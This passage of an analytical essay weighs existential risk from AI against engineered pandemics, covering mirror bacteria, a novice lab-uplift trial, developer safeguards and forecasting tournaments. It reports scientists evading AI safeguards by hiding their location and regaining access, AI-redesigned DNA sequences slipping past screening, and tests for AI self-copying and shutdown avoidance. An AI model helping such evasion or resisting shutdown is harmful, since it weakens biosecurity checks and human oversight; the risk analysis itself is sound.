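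Those remaining risks can greatly reduce how much future is preserved by preventing a pandemic. Ord puts the chance of destruction in the coming century at one in six. A civilisation that faced that risk every century could expect to last about six centuries, compared with about a thousand centuries if the risk were 0.1% a century. Saving it from a pandemic would therefore preserve more than 150 times as much future at the lower risk. Ord replies that today's high risk will not last, because humanity will either reduce it or destroy itself. Thorstad considers the idea that risk will fall by orders of magnitude and stay low among the most speculative in the field.

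His argument applies to AI as much as to disease, so it gives no reason to rank one above the other. But it creates a difficulty for anyone who believes that AI will pose a high risk century after century, because such a lasting risk would make preventing a pandemic less valuable for the long-term future.

Thorstad thinks pandemic prevention is worth doing for the millions of people it might save. In a 2025 podcast interview, Pierson and Gibert's *David Thorstad*, he credits effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, with warning of a pandemic before COVID-19. But he says preventing malaria might be worth more if the astronomical numbers of future people aren't counted.

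### Mirror life

The argument that humanity would recover from a pandemic depends on the outbreak ending, as ordinary outbreaks do. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, warned about mirror life, a kind of organism that might not go away. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. For example, DNA is right-handed, and cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would be made entirely from the opposite forms.

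The warning concerned mirror bacteria, which are not known to exist in nature. Some of its signatories had been working towards making them. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, which could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Few natural predators could keep them in check. One of the scientists compared living in a contaminated area to having a severe immunodeficiency, because dust or soil could be fatal.

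*The Four Pillars* (ASB, 2025) treats mirror bacteria as an extreme scenario in which one organism spreads worldwide within months and persists in soil and dust. ASB thinks the worst case could be existential, especially if the response was inadequate. Persistence would undermine the two main reasons for expecting survivors, because isolated groups could not wait for the danger to pass and people who left shelter would have trouble growing food. Sealed shelters need filters and spare parts, which a small group could hardly keep making for centuries. If the contamination lasted that long, a collapse would therefore be more likely to end in extinction than to leave a population of permanent foragers.

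*moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* stresses that the warning was only about mirror bacteria that feed on organic matter, not mirror viruses. Mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat, in part because they could not use our cells to reproduce. Nobody has observed a whole mirror bacterium, so claims about mirror bacteria are inferences from ordinary bacteria and individual mirror molecules. Mirror bacteria might grow poorly outside a laboratory, or some immune defences might work better than the scientists feared.

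In 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that no one could yet make mirror bacteria, though that might change in less than a decade. It calls them possibly the most dangerous biological risk now known. They may also be among the easiest to avoid, because they will not arise naturally and, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the people best placed to build them have called for a halt to the research. 80,000 Hours adds that scientists could probably get most of the benefits in safer ways. But a halt would have to hold in every country with the necessary skills for as long as the danger remained.

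### Lock-in after a pandemic

A pandemic could also damage the long-term future through the response to it. If an engineered plague killed a tenth of humanity, voters might accept permanent surveillance of laboratories, travel and private messages. Most governments lifted their COVID-19 restrictions once the emergency had passed. But after an engineered pandemic, people would still know how to make the pathogen, so a government could always cite the threat of another attack to keep the surveillance in place. If enforcing the rules required a world authority, the response would also remove the rival states that make dictatorship fragile.

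Fear of disease would not protect such an authority from succession struggles, defection or revolt. Without AI to replace its officials and soldiers, an oppressive health regime might last for generations but would have no realistic chance of lasting a million years.

A collapse could concentrate power in a different way. Suppose an island state of five million people closed its borders in time and kept its industry, while the rest of the world was reduced to a few scattered settlements. The island would have no serious rival and could claim the empty continents before anyone else recovered. As in the Americas after 1492, those least harmed by the disease would decide what happened to everyone else. Their values need not be bad, but the powerful would be much less varied than they are today, and no foreign state could resist them if they became tyrannical.

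Given enough time, the island's descendants would probably divide into competing societies, as large populations have before. But if the island had kept its computers and the knowledge needed to build advanced AI, its government might develop AGI before that happened. A pandemic that was not existential in itself could therefore leave one small government as the only one able to develop AGI, with nobody outside to stop it from making its rule permanent.

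## How AI changes biological risk

AI could raise or lower the chance of a pandemic, which could in turn determine who builds advanced AI. AI systems already explain laboratory work to beginners and help experts design biological molecules. Scientists use much the same systems to detect diseases and develop vaccines. The effect on total risk depends on how much a lack of knowledge keeps people from making dangerous pathogens, and on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

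### Knowledge and the other barriers

An attacker needs knowledge, materials, equipment, practical skill and time, and AI helps mainly with knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS International, AI systems can "lower existing expertise barriers" by interpreting scattered information and tailoring advice. They can also write laboratory instructions and suggest why an experiment failed. But according to a summary of the report on the law blog Inside Privacy, it is very uncertain how much this adds to real-world risk, because biological weapons are hard to produce in practice.

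Besides chatbots, researchers train specialised tools on biological data. According to BISI's *Global Risks and Governance Implications*, an article about the International AI Safety Report, 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools is both. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-source tool once people have downloaded it, whereas a chatbot company can refuse a request or close a user's account.

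AI removes much of experts' advantage on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026). Scale AI and several partners found that novices with AI did better on complex, computer-based biological tasks than novices with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several tests.

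### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 people had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that represent parts of the process of making a virus, with goals but no instructions. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

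The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded in all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Their result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

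Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), where it also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. In that analysis, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that AI probably had no large effect as of mid-2025.

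A modest gain on each task could still matter in a long project. Suppose a project has ten independent steps and AI raises the chance of passing each from 50% to 70%, which is also a 1.4-fold gain. The chance of finishing the project then rises 29-fold, from 0.5^10 ≈ 0.1% to 0.7^10 ≈ 2.8%. The trial shows no sign of gains multiplying like this. The pooled estimate for all three core tasks together was only 1.3-fold, though its range was almost as wide.

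Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching than by reading. But a lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. Homeland Security News Wire reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice. This matters for predicting the effect of later models, because a better model can correct bad advice much more easily than it can make up for a lack of manual skill.

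### What the trial cannot tell us about later models

Most of the models in the trial date from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only for the last two weeks. Developers have since released several newer generations of models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. Trials like theirs are also slow. Six months passed between the last session and publication, so even a study published quickly describes models that developers have already replaced.

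People may also get more out of the same models with practice. The participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. But nobody in the trial had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. The trial also included no experts, who are better at recognising a wrong answer and asking a useful follow-up question.

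Automation may in time reduce the need for manual skill. In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a standard protein. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the cost of ingredients fell from $698 to $422 per gram of protein, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. Professionals ran the experiment with expensive equipment, and a novice could not easily copy it, but it shows why a result about novices in an ordinary laboratory may not hold for long.

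### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have had to choose safeguards for their newest models without laboratory evidence about those models. Many use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company applies stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches one threshold if it can meaningfully help novices recreate a known weapon, and a higher one if it can help skilled scientists do dangerous research. In 2025 several developers strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help.

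Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that tests clearly placed its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, well below the level at which they could help skilled scientists do dangerous research. The evidence for its current models is no longer clear, so Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological questions. According to Anthropic, other developers have taken similar steps.

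Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial. The trial's result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's judgement of that generation, but it has little bearing on the models that the company is worried about now. The new restrictions do not prove that those models are dangerous, because a developer that restricts every model it cannot show to be safe will sometimes restrict a harmless one and hinder some medical research.

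### Suspected misuse

Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons but also have medical uses. The scientists were in places where Anthropic does not offer its services, and they hid their location or the purpose of their work. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

Anthropic's safeguards had mixed success. In one case, filters on the stronger models left a researcher with only the weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help. In another, a newer model drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. Two projects went ahead almost unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, and the people running these projects were experts working on new compounds. One operator regained access within days of losing it.

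Outsiders have drawn stronger conclusions than Anthropic did. In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read Anthropic's account before publication, says it gave "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic says it found state-linked research with possible military uses, but that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. It also found about 35 research efforts in a month of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* presents all 35 as potentially concerning, but Anthropic describes most as ordinary civilian science.

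The cases are good evidence that capable scientists want these models enough to evade controls. But scientists with laboratories and funding could have done much of the work anyway, so the cases are weak evidence about how much the models increase anyone's ability to do harm. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish and withheld the details others would need to check them.

### Detection, vaccines and screening

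AI can help defenders recognise an unfamiliar pathogen, diagnose patients and design vaccines or drugs. According to a bioengineer in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins attached to its intended target in 2022, and about half did by 2025. A team testing 20 designs would have had a 2% chance of at least one success in 2022 and would now be almost certain of one. The same progress could help someone alter a virus, but Kaelber expects these tools to produce cures before they cause harm.

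Designing a vaccine faster shortens only part of the response to an outbreak. Suppose that scientists need 30 days to detect an outbreak and 30 to design a vaccine, and that factories and clinics need another 120 to make and distribute it. If AI cuts the design stage to one day, the total falls from 180 days to 151. If infections doubled every ten days without slowing, there would be about 87% fewer of them when the vaccine arrived. Early detection and spare manufacturing capacity would still matter, because detection, manufacturing and distribution would take up 150 of the remaining 151 days.

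Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests, which can stop an attack before it starts. In October 2025 researchers reported that some sequences redesigned by AI could get past this software in computer tests. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies sent out fixes before the study appeared. The United States has since introduced new rules for ordering synthetic DNA. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

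These measures work better against some attackers than others. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, denying information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can usually get both, so other governments have to deter it.

### Alarm and restraint

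The economics writer Noah Smith is calm about most dangers from AI, but he worries about bioterrorism. His offhand guess is that AI-enabled bioterrorism has about a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation and a 30% chance of causing world-changing destruction. He imagines an angry teenager whose AI system has lost its safeguards and finds somebody else to do the laboratory work. Smith accepts that AI would also speed up vaccine development, but he thinks a well-designed virus could infect most people before anyone noticed it.

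This scenario avoids the difficulty that stopped most of the trial's participants, but it relies on suppliers filling orders without asking questions, which screening is meant to prevent. It also assumes that an AI system could design a working pathogen far worse than any known disease. Smith doesn't say what period his 10% covers, and a civilisation that collapsed might recover.

Epidemiologists tend to be more reserved. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), Katelyn Jetelina and Claire Dillavou point to the same trade-off as Fodor between lethality and spread, and add that dangerous work will require a physical laboratory for the foreseeable future. They accept that AI speeds up learning but leave open how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, quite a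 few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

Kaelber criticises both the people who expect an AI-designed supervirus to end civilisation and the biologists who dismiss the danger. He thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people change existing viruses in worrying ways, but cannot invent a new one from scratch or replace the supplies needed to make it. If so, the best preparation would be to get better at stopping pandemics of known viruses. He also doubts that slowing the leading chatbots would help much, because biologists mostly design molecules with other tools.

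I think Kaelber's position is the best supported for the next few years. The trial gives no reason to expect a sudden, large increase in capable novices, and Anthropic's cases involve people who were already skilled. Neither can rule out what Smith fears from later systems, particularly if automated laboratories become cheap and easy to hire.

### Counting a pandemic that AI made possible

A pandemic that an attacker could not have caused without AI counts as both an AI risk and a biological risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 3% from AI without any pandemic, 2% from pandemics that AI did not contribute to, and 2% from pandemics that AI makes possible. Assume for simplicity that at most one of these happens.

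| Where the AI-enabled pandemic goes | AI risk | Biological risk | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Under biology | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| Under both | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| In a category of its own | 3% | 2% | 5%, plus 2% |

AI is the greater risk in the first row and biology in the second, although nothing about the world has changed. In general, if *A* is the risk from AI alone, *B* the risk from biology alone and *M* the mixed risk, the ranking depends on where *M* goes whenever

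|*A* − *B*| < *M*.

Here the mixed risk is 2 percentage points and the difference is only 1, so the ranking depends on where the mixed risk is counted. If AI alone carried a 10% risk, AI would rank first in every row.

Counting the mixed risk twice overstates the total danger as 9% instead of 7%. But when estimating how much danger each kind of work could address, it is reasonable to count the 2% under both better safeguards on AI models and better pandemic defences, because either could prevent the same attack. For the same reason, their benefits do not simply add up.

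The table also leaves out the pandemics that AI prevents. Suppose that biological risk would be 3% without AI, and that AI-assisted defences have reduced this to the 2% in the table. Adding the 2% from AI-enabled attacks brings the total to 4%. Those attacks make up half of the total, but AI has raised it by only 1 percentage point overall. Someone deciding whether to restrict AI in biology needs this net figure, but safeguards against misuse have to address the full 2%.

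### AI catastrophes without loss of control

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, counts AI-enabled pandemics as an AI risk. It estimates about a 12% chance of an AGI-related existential catastrophe if people develop AGI by 2070. Loss of control accounts for 5.7 percentage points. The other 6.0 include nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or more severe while people still control it.

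The estimate starts from May 2023 forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, which gave a 38% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened. Multiplying these gives about a 17% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, and dividing by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26%. The essay then works through scenarios that differ in how intense competition is, how quickly AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI is misaligned. It attributes 35% of the catastrophes to loss of control and estimates that about 63% of those would be unrecoverable, compared with about 35% of the rest.

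The accounting problem affects the first step. Metaculus asked about an "artificial intelligence failure-mode", and some forecasters may have counted a pandemic started by a person with an AI assistant as biological. If so, the 26% would already leave out many such pandemics, and assigning 65% of it to catastrophes without loss of control would be wrong. The essay treats mixed causes the opposite way, counting a war that misaligned AI helped to start as loss of control. It would presumably count a takeover in which AI used a pathogen the same way.

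The argument for equal shares also depends on many wars and pandemics being permanent disasters. The essay treats a dystopia as unrecoverable if it has less than an even chance of ending within 1,000 years, a much weaker standard than Ord's. If only 10% of the catastrophes without loss of control were truly permanent, they would contribute 1.7 percentage points, less than a quarter of the total, instead of 6.0.

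## How likely each catastrophe is thought to be

Nobody can count how often civilisations like ours end, so every probability of an existential catastrophe is a judgment. Some figures, such as Ord's, Fodor's and Carlsmith's, are each one person's estimate, while others are medians from groups. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran an informal survey in 2008. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers several times since 2016. In its third poll, half the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and a smaller study of sceptical and concerned forecasters in 2023. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts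 in late 2025 for a project based at MIT and the University of Queensland (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Who, and when they answered | Outcome | By | AI | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 2.05% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 3.3% (engineered) |
| Fodor, 2020 | Extinction | 2120 | 0.0005% | 0.0002% (engineered) |
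| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5% | – |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 1.8% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.012% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | 1.01% |
| AI Impacts' third poll, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% | – |
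| Sceptical forecasters, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% | – |
| Concerned forecasters, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% | – |
| Saeri and colleagues' panel, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) | – |

The highest AI estimate, 21.5%, uses the loosest definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues would count an AI failure as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion. Their estimate covers one of 24 kinds of risk, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and assumes that companies and governments take no further precautions. With cost-effective precautions, it falls to 12%. In the tournament, where a catastrophe had to kill at least a tenth of humanity, the median estimates for AI by 2030 were 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among specialists.

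To compare AI with pathogens, the same people should judge both by the same definition. The tournament comes closest to this.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament included 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in particular risks or in existential risk as a whole. From June to October 2022 they debated 59 questions. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online within their own group, and later debated them with the other group. Prizes rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task. It treats their forecasts as the gold standard for estimating biological catastrophe but cautions that they may be wrong.

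It is hard to reward someone now for a correct forecast about 2100, and impossible to reward a correct forecast of extinction. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the specialists would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. If the specialists' median for some risk were 3%, a forecaster who predicted they would say 4% would score better than one who predicted 15%, whatever the true risk. The hope is that forecasters who expect their peers to reason carefully will do best by reasoning carefully themselves.

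Reciprocal scoring can also reward familiarity with a group's habits. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters scored higher than specialists only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The best scorers gave lower risks. The top fifth of specialists gave a median risk of extinction from AI of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI specialists, but that top fifth was only five people. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a technical report on the method, says the gains in information might be modest and extend only one to five years ahead.

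Teams debated lesser biological dangers, such as laboratory leaks, biological weapons and pathogens that kill more than 1% of people, but not pathogens able to kill a tenth of humanity or cause extinction. The funders feared that a written debate about those could give somebody dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about them only in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion or written reasons. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that 73 superforecasters and seven biology specialists completed the second survey. Forecasters therefore gave their final AI figures after months of argument about catastrophe and extinction from AI, but gave the matching pathogen figures after arguing only about smaller outbreaks and attacks. This difference probably matters less because few people changed their minds during the tournament.

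### Close as catastrophes, far apart as extinction risks

Superforecasters gave AI and pathogens similar chances of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, but very different chances of causing extinction:

- catastrophe: 2.13% / 1.8% ≈ 1.2
- extinction: 0.38% / 0.012% ≈ 32

Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure shows roughly how often the forecasters expected a catastrophe to lead to extinction. The result is about 18% for AI (0.38 / 2.13) and about 0.7% for pathogens (0.012 / 1.8). This fits the earlier arguments about isolated groups and natural immunity, since a disease does not seek out the people it missed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests the same explanation, noting that an AI could hunt down the survivors.

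These are ratios of medians, so they may not describe any one forecaster's beliefs. The pathogen figures are also sums of two medians, and such a sum does not generally equal the median of the total. The 1.8% is 0.8% for engineered pathogens plus 1% for natural ones, and the 0.012% is 0.01% plus 0.0018%.

The specialists' ratio is much smaller, at about 3 to 1. They put the chance of extinction at 3% from AI and 1.01% from pathogens. Other people who estimated both risks arrived at similar ratios, although they disagreed widely about how large the risks are. The ratio is 3 to 1 for Ord, 2.4 to 1 in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, and 2.5 to 1 for Fodor, whose figure for AI is 20,000 times lower than Ord's.

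One reason to trust the ratios more than the levels is that some people are gloomier than others about every risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave higher figures for AI tended to give higher figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. Dividing one figure by the other would partly cancel out a general tendency to exaggerate. But the similar ratios do not independently confirm one another, because Sandberg, Bostrom and Ord were colleagues at Oxford and Fodor was responding to Ord. Ord also says each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. If his figures for AI and engineered pandemics were off by that much in opposite directions, AI could be 27 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics or only a third as dangerous.

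Everyone who judged both AI and biological risks rated AI as more likely to cause extinction. But superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly twice the chance they gave AI.

### Who answered, and how the question was put

The tournament's specialists were not a random sample of their fields. The organisers advertised partly through groups that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already believed that humanity might end this century were probably keener to spend months discussing it. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been even less representative.

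The biology specialists are the weakest part of the evidence. Fourteen joined the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey. With seven people, the median is simply the fourth-highest answer. Even if they had been a random sample of biology specialists, the range from their second-lowest to their second-highest answer would contain the true median only

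1 − 2 × (1 + 7)/2⁷ = 87.5%

of the time. To be 95% confident, one would have to use the whole range from the lowest answer to the highest. The specialists' ratio of 3 to 1 therefore rests on a denominator that a few different volunteers could have changed a great deal.

Estimates of AI risk can depend mostly on who is surveyed. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The question assumed that AI development goes ahead unimpeded, which also raises the estimate. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that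 the results suggest these researchers are not concerned about an existential threat from AI.

AI Impacts tried to reach the whole field by inviting about 20,000 researchers, but most did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, telling Scientific American that many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If others declined for the same reason, the 5% figure is too high as a measure of opinion in the field, though nobody knows by how much.

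The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. The institute then showed the same people examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to give their answer again by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

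The second version changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the drop. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting online on the institute's announcement, argues that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament because the specialists had mostly thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

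Such an effect could distort the ratios as well as the levels. If people who answer in percentages are reluctant to go far below 1%, their answers for small risks will bunch together just above it. The specialists' 1.01% for pathogens might then be far higher than what they believe and their 3% for AI only somewhat higher, so the ratio they believe would be larger than 3 to 1.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

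By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's short-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than specialists. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to that result and to AI's results on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while specialists had given an average of 24.6%.

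If the four outcomes were independent, the evidence would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by

(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65 to 1.

The four surprises are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in AI caused them all. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the specialists by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. That is still a reason to distrust superforecasters' expectations about the pace of AI.

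Over all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a rule that predicted no change. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. One explanation is that the specialists expected faster change in every field and happened to be right about AI.

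The quarter of participants who were most accurate on the short-range questions were not clearly more or less worried about long-term risk, up to 2100, than the least accurate. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can do so over long ones. The next large batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

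Superforecasters' answers suggest how much their mistake about speed matters. In the survey after the tournament, they put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Specialists' estimate rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' reasoning but considers AGI by 2070 almost certain would therefore put the risk at about 1%, more than four times the superforecasters' figure but still well below the specialists'. The ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk would rise too, unless AGI also made engineered pandemics more likely.

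### Sceptics and believers in the same room

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a study of why people disagree about AI. In April and May 2023 it paired 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 specialists who were concerned about AI. The participants read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the debate.

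The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, and found the concerned group through Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the wider effective altruism community. The gap between the groups is therefore not evidence of how common either view is. The study is more useful for showing where they disagreed. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for others.

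The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress therefore weakens the sceptical case less than it first appears to, because a forecaster can misjudge when AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that killing everyone would be difficult.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, for instance, a useful question might concern an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, the sceptic would move to 3.37%, and if it did not, to 0.41%. Those two answers average out at the original figure:

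0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

For both groups combined, the question most likely to narrow the disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. More test results of the kind published in 2025 and 2026 are therefore unlikely to produce agreement soon.

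Incentives may partly explain why people changed their views so little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months neither side in the original tournament had changed the other's views much. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. This is a reason to be cautious about the concerned group's 20% forecast, though it can't show that they are wrong about AI.

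### Lock-in with survivors

The tournament's questions leave out much of what makes AI risk distinctive. If AI systems or a dictator took permanent control and eight billion people survived, the event would count neither as extinction nor as a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. The later study did cover existential catastrophe, but its definition would exclude a rich and stable tyranny. It counted only extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for a million years.

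Ord's definition includes permanent dystopias, but he lists dystopian scenarios among "other" human-made risks, which he puts at 1 in 50 in total. It is also unclear how much human misuse of AI his 1 in 10 estimate covers. AI Impacts asked about permanent disempowerment together with extinction, so its 5% cannot be split between them. Saeri and colleagues name "authoritarian lock-in" as an example of a catastrophic outcome, and their panel gave an 18% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from the concentration of power through AI. But an expert could have reached that figure by thinking of financial losses or temporary damage to democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that authoritarian lock-in might belong with harms far worse than a million deaths.

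The sceptics in the 2023 study were much less reassuring about outcomes short of extinction. They gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Both groups also expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group. Neither answer is a forecast of lock-in, because a period of unhappiness could end and some participants thought that AI might become the main force shaping the future without causing harm.

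Counting permanent outcomes with survivors could raise or lower the superforecasters' ratio of 32 to 1. Suppose that a tenth of the catastrophes they expected to fall short of extinction turned out to be permanent, whether AI or a pathogen caused them. The chance of an existential catastrophe would be

- from AI: 0.38% + 0.1 × (2.13% − 0.38%) ≈ 0.56%
- from pathogens: 0.012% + 0.1 × (1.8% − 0.012%) ≈ 0.19%,

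and the ratio would fall to about 3 to 1. If AI also had a 1% chance of taking permanent control without killing a tenth of humanity, the ratio would rise to about 8 to 1.

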